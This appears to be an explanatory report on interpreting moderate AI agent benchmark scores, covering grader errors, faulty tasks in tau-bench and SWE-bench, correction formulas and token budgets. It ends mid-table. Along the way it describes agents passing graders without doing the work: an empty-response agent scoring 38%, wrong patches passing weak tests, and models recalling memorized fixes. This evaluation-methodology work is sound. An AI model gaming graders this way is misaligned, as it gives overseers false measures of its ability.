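# What moderate benchmark scores mean for AI agents

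## How an agent benchmark turns runs into a score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Researchers test how good an agent is by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, each with a way of checking the result. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, give debugging software and finding security holes as typical problems. They stress that the model works in a loop, where it uses a tool, sees what happened and tries something else. Developers usually publish one percentage, roughly the share of tasks the agent completed.

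Many of these percentages are in the middle of the scale. Even if the arithmetic is correct, a score of 50% does not necessarily mean that the agent can do about half of this kind of work, or that it has a lot of room to improve. Following a task from when the agent receives it to when it is counted in the score shows why.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

The XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks on a desktop computer. In one of them, the agent's instruction is to file a reimbursement through a company's clumsy old expense portal. The environment, meaning everything the agent can look at and change, is a real desktop system. The designers stocked it with receipts, a policy guide and an earlier expense report, and built working copies of an email service and a bank's website. Every run starts from the same state.

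The agent has to read the guide for account codes, find the right amount in messy receipts, match orders against email and bank records, and find the employee's details in the earlier report. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can settle, so the agent should stop and ask. A second language model plays the user. People take a median of about 1.6 hours to complete a task in this set.

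A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software that turns this text into actions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. At each step of the expense claim, the scaffold sends the model a new screenshot, the model replies with a proposed action, such as a click or a line of code, and the scaffold executes it.

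*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as one model plus one scaffold. This seems like the right unit, because a headline that credits a score to the model alone leaves out the scaffold's effect. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four scaffolds with several models and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark.

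A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. On the original OSWorld, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a run ends when the benchmark signals completion, something in the environment crashes, or the agent uses up a fixed number of steps. Limits vary widely between benchmarks. OSWorld 2.0 allows 500 steps in its main results, while *Beyond Memory* (2026) lists 50 text actions for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and 30 tool calls for ClinDiag, a set of diagnosis cases in which submitting a diagnosis ends the run whether or not the diagnosis is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can finish cleanly without solving the task, and that a run that breaks off abnormally can still earn credit for what it left behind.

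The grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the run succeeded. OSWorld 2.0 mostly uses programs, which compare the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. Language models judge what a program can't easily check, such as whether an email suits its context, and their judgments make up about 12% of the total score. The agent's own account of the run doesn't count. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

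### How this differs from a question-and-answer test

A multiple-choice test needs questions and an answer key. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an agent benchmark also needs a working environment with tools and a method for grading unstructured results such as edited files or code. Both have to be built, and both can have bugs.

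Tasks also have no single correct sequence of actions to compare a run against. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, therefore uses what *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls final-state evaluation. The designers write out one correct series of tool calls and record the state it leads to. Any conversation that ends in an equivalent state passes, regardless of the steps taken. OSWorld 2.0 also checks final states and does not require its checkpoints to be met in any particular order.

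Agents use this freedom. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the visible screen. At least one of the tasks can be solved either way. Anthropic's engineers advise grading the result rather than the path because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't think of. However, a check on the final state misses wasted effort and a badly handled conversation.

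Length also matters because a wrong entry early in the expense claim changes the state in which every later step takes place, while an error on a written question affects only that question. Kapoor and colleagues note that a single run often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and that agents can get stuck in loops in ways that a model answering one question can't.

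### From verdicts to a percentage

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks and the evaluators run the agent $R$ times on each. Let $S_{i,r}$ be 1 if the grader passes run $r$ on task $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The pass rate is the mean over tasks and runs:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N R}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} S_{i,r}$$

With 100 tasks and three runs of each, 150 passes out of 300 runs give a score of 50%. If some tasks get more runs than others, evaluators should average within each task first, or the tasks with extra runs will count for more. They also need a rule for which runs to include. *HATS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, repeats a run only after a technical fault such as a network error. It keeps runs in which the agent made mistakes, and it counts near misses as failures.

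The 1 or 0 for a run often condenses several checks, and the way of condensing them can matter more than anything the agent does. Krsteski and colleagues took three benchmarks that record several checks per task and rescored the same runs under different rules:

| Benchmark | Every check must pass | Average share of checks passed | At least half the checks must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
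| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The strict rule and the average ranked the agents in almost the same order, though there were few agents to rank. But the scores differed greatly between the two methods. On HarveyAI-Lab, agents almost never succeeded under the strict rule but got almost a third of the way on average.

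Scores on OSWorld 2.0 also depend on whether partial work counts. The best agent at the benchmark's release, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. A reader has to know which scoring rule produced that figure before comparing it with either of the earlier ones.

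### What counts as moderate

No standard defines which scores are moderate. Krsteski and colleagues place 68% and 71% in an "intermediate" band and treat 57% as low; these figures are averages over groups of benchmarks, using the best agent on each task. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tested 24 models on 750 tool-use tasks, reports a top score of 51% and describes the benchmark as "far from solved". But it counts a task as solved only if all three runs succeed, so the same agent's average pass rate per run is at least 51% and probably higher. More broadly, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency NIST that closed in March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

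In this report, a moderate score is a pass rate between about 30% and 70%. These cutoffs are a working convention and don't mark any abrupt change.

### Two things called headroom

People who look at a moderate score often say that the agent has headroom. They can mean two different things by it.

Room on the scale is the distance between an agent's score and the highest score the benchmark allows. That maximum can be below 100%, because some tasks may be impossible to pass. In DynamicMCPBench, every model failed the same 31% of tasks. The leading agent scored 51%, so it could gain another 49 points if all of those tasks are possible, but only 18 if none are.

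The other is unused ability, meaning what the model could already do with a larger budget or a better scaffold but did not show in the test. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing, is an extreme case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the model with the standard scaffold, which lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning from one call to the next. (These are not plain pass rates. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, in a comment that OpenAI published, ties the result to how few actions the agent needs compared with people.) The second scaffold recovered 37.2 of the 37.3 points missing from the first score, so almost all of that gap was unused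 ability rather than ability the model still had to develop.

An agent's score can also be well below the maximum when the agent has no unused ability. If it fails half the tasks under any budget and any scaffold, raising its score takes a better model.

### The argument behind the common reading

The argument "The agent scored 50%, so it can do about half of such work and has much room to improve" needs seven premises, most of which are unstated.

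1. **The verdicts are right.** Zhu and colleagues break this into two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass a run if and only if the agent solved the task.
2. **The agent had the resources it needed.** Otherwise some failures reflect a step limit or a poor scaffold, and the score understates what the model can do.
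3. **The average describes what the agent does on a given task.** "Half of the tasks" and "half of the time" are different claims, and the pass rate is the same for both.
4. **The evaluators know how difficult the tasks are.** Half of a set of five-minute chores is a much smaller achievement than half of a set of week-long projects.
5. **The benchmark can tell agents apart.** If the same agent could easily have scored 45% or 55%, a rival's 54% means little.
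6. **The figure is still current.** A score describes one model and one scaffold at one date, and people go on quoting it after better ones have appeared.
7. **The tasks resemble real work.** The words "such work" in the conclusion refer to work outside the benchmark.

These premises can fail together without making the score look odd. A lenient grader raises a score and a tight budget lowers it, so a benchmark with both problems might well produce an unremarkable 50%.

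A small example shows how much the first three premises matter on their own. In this example, four agents each score 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 50 tasks and fails the rest. The erratic agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. The third agent faces 30 faulty tasks, where even perfect work is marked as a failure, and solves 50 of the other 70. The fourth runs out of budget on 30 tasks it could have finished.

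| Agent | Highest possible score | Room on the scale | Unused ability | Success on sound tasks with enough budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100% | 50 points | none | 50%, always the same tasks |
| Erratic | 100% | 50 points | none in a single attempt | 50% on each task |
| Faulty tasks | 70% | 20 points | none | 71% |
| Short of budget | 100% | 50 points | 30 points | 80% |

The common reading fits only the steady agent, and even there it omits the most useful fact, that an employer could learn which 50 tasks to hand over. No task is safe to hand to the erratic agent without checking the result, since in two runs of every task it can be expected to pass 25 tasks twice and 75 at least once. The agent that met faulty tasks is considerably better than its score and has little left to gain on this benchmark. The agent that ran short would pass most of the tasks it failed if it had a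 larger budget.

The percentage alone isn't enough to tell the four apart. Running the whole set again reveals the erratic agent, because only about half of its passes repeat. Putting known correct solutions through the grader identifies the faulty tasks. A log of how each run ended shows that thirty stopped at the limit.

Actual scores can mix these cases. According to Anthropic's engineers, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computations of published research. A researcher then found that some answers had been marked wrong because of rounding, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After those problems were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%.

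## Wrong verdicts from graders and faulty tasks

A pass rate is the share of runs that the grader passes, and the grader's verdicts can be wrong. The grader may pass a run in which the agent didn't do the task (a false pass) or fail one in which the agent did (a false fail). Reading 50% as "can do about half of such work" therefore assumes that the agent did every task it passed and can't do any it failed.

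A verdict can also be correct and still give no information about the agent. If a task depends on a website that has since closed, the grader is right to record a failure, but no agent could have succeeded. Zhu and colleagues call the two conditions behind the first premise outcome validity, which means that verdicts match what the agent did, and task validity, which means that success on a task depends only on the ability it is meant to test. The CORE-Bench evaluation with the rounding errors and impossible tasks violated both conditions.

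### A do-nothing agent that scored 38%

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist, mainly for people who build benchmarks, and used it to assess ten popular ones. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, and seven in task validity. All ten had gaps in how they reported results, and in eight cases the developers had not acknowledged weaknesses in the design or implementation.

The clearest case is τ-bench, where the grader checks the final state of a customer-service database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without checking the rules. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that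 did nothing scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

A score of 38% is in the moderate range, so a moderate score on the airline tasks doesn't show that the agent did anything. Only 6% of requests in the same benchmark's retail tasks are of this kind, so the flaw matters much less there.

Errors in the other benchmarks went in both directions. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its tests varied the input values but never the shape or memory layout of the data. OSWorld understated what agents could do because websites had changed since its release. Those changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered a leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 points. In WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the problems changed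 scores by only 1.4 to 5.2 points. These findings suggest that errors can range from a point or two to more than half of a moderate score, though they date from 2025 and some of the benchmarks have newer versions.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

Evaluators who know how often a grader errs can correct for it. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate and $p$ the observed pass rate. Let $a$ be the false-pass rate, meaning the share of unsuccessful runs that the grader passes, and $b$ the false-fail rate, meaning the share of successful runs that it fails. Observed passes come from successful runs that the grader got right and unsuccessful runs that it got wrong:

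$$p = \theta(1-b) + (1-\theta)a$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-a}{1-a-b}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI evaluations graded by a language model.

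Suppose an agent scores 50%, the false-pass rate is 10% and the false-fail rate is 15%. The true rate is then (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.15), or about 53%. Out of 100 runs, the grader fails about 8 that succeeded and passes about 5 that didn't. Roughly one verdict in eight is wrong, but the score is off by only three points because most of the errors cancel. The score is therefore good enough for estimating how many tasks the agent did, but the verdicts are too unreliable for identifying which ones.

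With a false-pass rate of 38% and no false fails, an observed score of 50% falls to (0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 19%. This corrected score is probably too low for most agents on τ-bench's airline tasks, because the 38% describes an agent that never changes the database. An agent that attempts a task and fails will often make a change it shouldn't have, which the grader catches. Its false-pass rate is therefore likely to be lower, but nobody can tell how much lower without checking its runs.

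This is a general weakness of the formula, which treats $a$ and $b$ as properties of the grader that stay the same for every agent and task. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for evaluators who measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for several models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct a model's judgments of whether two reviewers had made similar points. It measured the error rates on pairs that included AI reviews and had to assume that they also held for pairs of human reviews, an assumption it calls plausible but untested.

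The error rates also have to be estimated, usually from a sample of runs that people have graded by hand. Small samples make the correction very uncertain. Suppose the 10% false-pass rate came from 20 unsuccessful runs, of which the grader had passed two. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1% to 32%. With the false-fail rate held at 15%, the corrected score could be anywhere from 34% to 58%. The formula can also return impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a film catalog was estimated from three hand-labeled examples, and three of the four corrected figures for that catalog were below zero.

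Dividing by $1-a-b$ is also unreliable when the grader is poor. As the two error rates approach a total of 100%, the denominator approaches zero, so small mistakes in estimating $a$ or $b$ change the result a lot. At exactly 100%, the grader passes good and bad runs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about which runs were good.

The formula corrects only for problems with outcome validity. When a task is impossible, the grader is correct to mark it as failed, so the task doesn't show up in either error rate. Evaluators have to find such tasks and remove them from the total.

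### Runs that nobody graded

The assumption that a grader errs equally on all agents fails badly in a case that Liu (2026) describes in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, published in November. Liu rechecked two public leaderboards from their released records, without running any agent. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues built to make agent evaluations more consistent. The other was the leaderboard for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

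HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist is meant for many kinds of work. On the 41 tasks that involve reading or changing the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. A reader could conclude that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialized work.

But the grader ran on only 51% of the Generalist's runs, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's. τ-bench computes a result only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a last message and exited before either happened, and HAL recorded those runs as failures.

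Liu then graded the missing runs under the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43% while Tool-Calling's barely changed, closing the 13-point gap between them. HAL had recorded about 30% of the Generalist's successes as failures but almost none of Tool-Calling's, so no single false-fail rate for the benchmark could have corrected both scores.

The regrading shows that the published gap was an artifact of grading, but the tie is weaker evidence that the Generalist is as good at the work. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks in which the agent only has to look something up. On those tasks, the rule passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, which is also how a do-nothing agent scores 38%. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed runs contain the required change. When each model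 is considered separately, the Generalist still trails for seven of the nine, often by margins too small to mean much.

Liu found three more errors of this sort. HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice, so 70 of 134 runs appeared to use exactly double what they really used. The saved records of agents' actions also included actions the grader took while working out the right answer. When Liu regraded old τ²-bench runs with the benchmark's newer software, four scores on its telecom tasks fell by 59 to 82 points because the software misread how the runs had been recorded. None of these problems triggered an error message, and the wrong numbers all looked like ordinary results.

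Liu proposes some cheap checks:

- Leaderboards should publish the share of runs that reached the grader. A row with a pass rate of 30% and a graded share of 51% would have stopped most readers from drawing conclusions.
- They should count each model call once when adding up costs, and print the ratio between the raw total and the corrected one. A ratio of exactly two is a sign of a bug.
- Every action in a log should have a label that says whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced it. In HAL's airline records, 68% contained actions by the grader.
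- Every score should name the version of the grader and of the tasks behind it, and anyone who regrades old runs should publish the changes task by task.
- Lists of known errors should travel inside the archives, because people who download the logs may never see a notice on the website.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors that concerned them within five weeks and added notes to the leaderboard. The Generalist's rows now carry a warning that the scores are a lower bound. As of early November 2026, the archived numbers had not changed.

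### Patches that pass weak tests

Grading a coding task looks more objective, because the grader runs tests that either pass or fail. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, gives the agent a real issue from an open-source project and the code from before the fix. The agent writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others check that the patch didn't break anything else.

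The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that someone else might submit. In one task, for example, a program passes a database password to another program that accepts only text. The correct fix converts the password to text first, but the original test tries only a text password, so 25 submitted patches that left out this step passed.

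Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, first strengthened the tests by having a language model write new ones for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model write plausible but wrong patches, checked which of these still passed, and added tests to catch them. They applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, and retested the 11,041 passing patches from its 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about 20%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

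The rate differs between agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) calculated it for each of the 30 agents. The strengthened tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the rate ranges from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. That spread is larger than chance would produce, which is another reason not to apply one error rate to every agent. The difference also affects rankings.

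The new tests could themselves be wrong, because tests that a model writes with the reference fix in view may accept only that exact fix. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found such tests in 53 of them, and revised or removed those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15%. The team also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that 53 in 500 is the share of tasks with a problematic test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject, which remains unknown.

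The estimate also depends on how thoroughly people search for false passes. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to add tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. An estimate of 15% to 20% seems reasonable for the average agent's false passes on this benchmark, but a more thorough search might well find more.

The false-pass rate in the correction formula is the share of unsuccessful runs that passed. The 17.7% figure is the share of passes that are wrong, so it can't be used there. The two shares are very different for the top agent, which passed 394 of the 500 tasks. Only 311 of those solutions also passed the stronger tests. The other 83 are 21% of its passes and 44% of the 189 tasks it hadn't solved. Entering 21% in the formula would give a corrected score of 73%, well above the actual 62%.

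When an audit reports the shares of passes and fails that were wrong, it works better to subtract the wrong passes from the observed score and add the wrong fails. If 17.7% of passes and no fails are wrong, a score of 50% becomes about 41%.

### Successful runs that the grader failed

Adding wrongly failed runs back to a score requires an audit of the failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failed. The agents in these runs all operated websites or desktop software. Two language models from different companies independently reviewed each run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers. A majority vote settled the remaining disputes.

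| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong or uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All five | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Grading errors and task faults differ by benchmark. On OSWorld, the checks on the computer's final state missed valid solutions that the designers hadn't thought of, and one task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. On WebArena, a text-comparison check rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, agents ran into search engines that didn't work and human-verification pages.

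The samples are small, so the figures for single benchmarks are rough. Even for all 150 runs, the 95% interval is 10.4% to 22.0%. Labelers also disagreed about what counts as a wrong verdict. On the 104 runs that everyone labeled, one model called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one human group called 20.2% wrong. Those runs were unusually difficult because they included all the disagreements. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they could not estimate false passes on OSWorld.

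For an agent that scores 50% on OSWorld, 8 false fails in every 57 fails would mean about 7 points of missing credit. If OSWorld also had SWE-bench Verified's rate of false passes, the agent would lose about 9 points, for a corrected score of 48%. These rates come from different benchmarks, so the combined result is only an illustration, but it suggests that a moderate score could be nearly right even when 16 of every 100 verdicts are wrong.

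### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove faulty tasks. In the original SWE-bench from 2023, some tests rejected correct fixes, and some problem descriptions left out what the tests checked. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as a more reliable measure, and AI companies soon reported their scores on it with most major releases.

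On February 23, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. By then the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

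In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. One such test loads a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One of these tasks was based on a fix for three separate bugs, and its description covered only one of them, but its tests checked all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

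The 59% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. Faulty tasks are likely to be overrepresented in such a sample. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that estimating the rate for the full benchmark would require a representative sample. Still, the audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. If agents could pass none of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

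The choice of sample also affects which faults an audit can find. Reviewing failures reveals tests that are too strict, but a task with weak tests mostly produces passes, so it would rarely have entered OpenAI's sample. Yu and colleagues started from passes and found weak tests, with at least one wrongly passed patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. Because the benchmark has both problems, neither audit alone shows whether its scores are too high or too low.

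OpenAI's other reason for retiring the benchmark was contamination, meaning that a model's training data contained some of the tasks or their answers. The tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes are widely available online. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced a parameter of that name in about the right version.

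To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, over up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some of the tasks, so they had seen part of the benchmark. The test didn't measure how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate.

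Contamination makes a task less valid because an agent can pass without being able to find the fix itself. The grader's verdict is still correct, since the patch works and the tests pass. When a strict test demands a detail that the description leaves out, an agent that remembers the original fix can pass, while a more capable agent that doesn't remember it will probably fail, so these faulty tasks partly measure memory.

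### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's checks had found much less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The recommendation lasted five months. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI published an audit of the new benchmark in July 2026, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

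OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it checked the benchmark for broken tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, running tests and looking at how models had failed, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%.

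It is reassuring that two independent methods gave similar numbers, but both started from the same 286 tasks, so neither estimate includes any faults that the filter missed among the other 445. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it seems more likely to have missed tests that are too easy than tests that are too strict.

The faults fall into four main types, and they don't all push scores in the same direction:

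| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests insist on details that the instructions don't mention | Lowers them |
| Underspecified instructions | The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests | Lowers them |
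| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes | Raises them |

One task asks the agent to turn table-of-contents entries into text with an exact layout. In the instructions' examples, each line starts with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that follows the instructions exactly fails, and the only ways to pass are to disobey them or to know the original code.

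Low-coverage tests are the fault that inflates scores, and their frequency is the least certain because the two groups of reviewers disagreed most about them. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the investigating agents chose it for 4.1%.

An agent can also pass some graders without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because of such cases.

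OpenAI retracted its recommendation. It now wants new benchmarks with tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, because the text and tests people produce while working together on a project often don't form a self-contained task.

### What 50% on SWE-bench Pro could mean

Suppose 30% of the tasks are faulty and an agent scores 50%. If no agent can pass a faulty task, this agent passes 71% of the sound tasks, like the agent with faulty tasks in the earlier example of four agents.

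But the best model scored 80.3% on these same tasks. Passing every sound task would account for only 70 points, so at least 10.3 points must have come from the faulty 30%. That means the model passed at least 34% of the faulty tasks. This minimum is 28% using the lower estimate of 27.4% faulty tasks, and 42% using the higher estimate of 34.1%. The real share is probably larger, because the model is unlikely to have passed every sound task. If it passed 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 58% of the faulty ones.

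Low-coverage tests make passing easier, but they explain only part of this. On the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points of the model's score came from faulty tasks, and at most 9.4 of those could have come from tasks with low-coverage tests. On the investigating agents' count, the figures are 7.7 and 4.1. So on either count, the model passed at least 15% to 20% of the tasks whose main fault should have made a correct solution fail.

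This could happen in several ways. An unfair task can still be solvable if an agent studies the surrounding code and guesses the convention that the tests expect. Reviewers may have labeled some workable tasks as broken. Or the model may have remembered the original fix. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, included a warning about memorization with the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Readers can't tell from the overall score which explanations apply. The difference matters because guessing a project's conventions is a useful skill, while remembering its old fixes won't help with a new bug.

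For the agent at 50%, everything depends on how many of the faulty tasks it passed:

| Share of faulty tasks passed | Success on sound tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| One third | 57% |
| Half | 50% |
| All | 29% |

A weaker agent probably passes fewer of the faulty tasks than the best model does, which would favor the upper rows. But an agent that has memorized much of these projects or often submits incomplete fixes could do better on the faulty tasks than on the sound ones.

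Anyone with a list of the faulty tasks could exclude them and calculate the agent's success rate on the sound ones. OpenAI published its estimates but, as Ganhotra points out, not the labels for individual tasks. He argues that a leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the results of any review, the unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. Without the labels, an outside reader who sees a score of 50% on SWE-bench Pro can tell only that the agent's success rate on sound tasks is between 29% and 71%.

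## How much budget and tooling the agent was given

Even when a task is sound and the grader grades the run correctly, an agent can fail just because the evaluators stopped it too early or gave it poor tools. People commonly take each failed run behind a moderate score to show something the model can't do, which assumes that the agent had enough budget and adequate tools.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. It includes setting a token budget (how much text the agent may read and write in one run), choosing a scaffold, and deciding whether the agent may retry after a wrong answer. With poor elicitation, a model performs below its ability, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold.

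### Why a score under a limit is a lower bound

If an agent reaches a limit of 2 million tokens without solving a task, the failure shows only that 2 million tokens weren't enough on that attempt. The agent might have finished after another 100,000 tokens or another 40 million, or it might never have finished.

Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens at which run $i$ first reaches a correct solution, or infinity if it never does. The share of $n$ runs that succeed within a budget of $t$ tokens is

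$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A run that succeeds within 2 million tokens also succeeds within 10 million, so $S(t)$ can rise with the budget but can't fall. This makes a score at one limit a lower bound on the score at any higher limit.

The argument holds only if the agent keeps its credit after reaching a correct answer, because an agent that continues working can spoil a good solution. The agent must also work the same way under both limits, and one that is told its limit is low may plan differently. The bound applies to every solution the grader would pass, including incorrect ones.

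A log of how each run ended also limits how much more tokens could help. If an agent solved 50% of its tasks and another 10% of its runs stopped at the token limit, more tokens alone could raise its score to at most 60% with the same scaffold, because the other 40% of runs ended for other reasons.

### What larger budgets added

The most thorough test so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold.

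Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended if the agent kept submitting the same one. In half the runs, the agent saw whether each answer was correct, and in the rest it saw only that the answer had been saved. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

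The team compared these budgets with those evaluators typically use. For the two software benchmarks, where published limits are in minutes or steps, it estimated the equivalent number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget in this test | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
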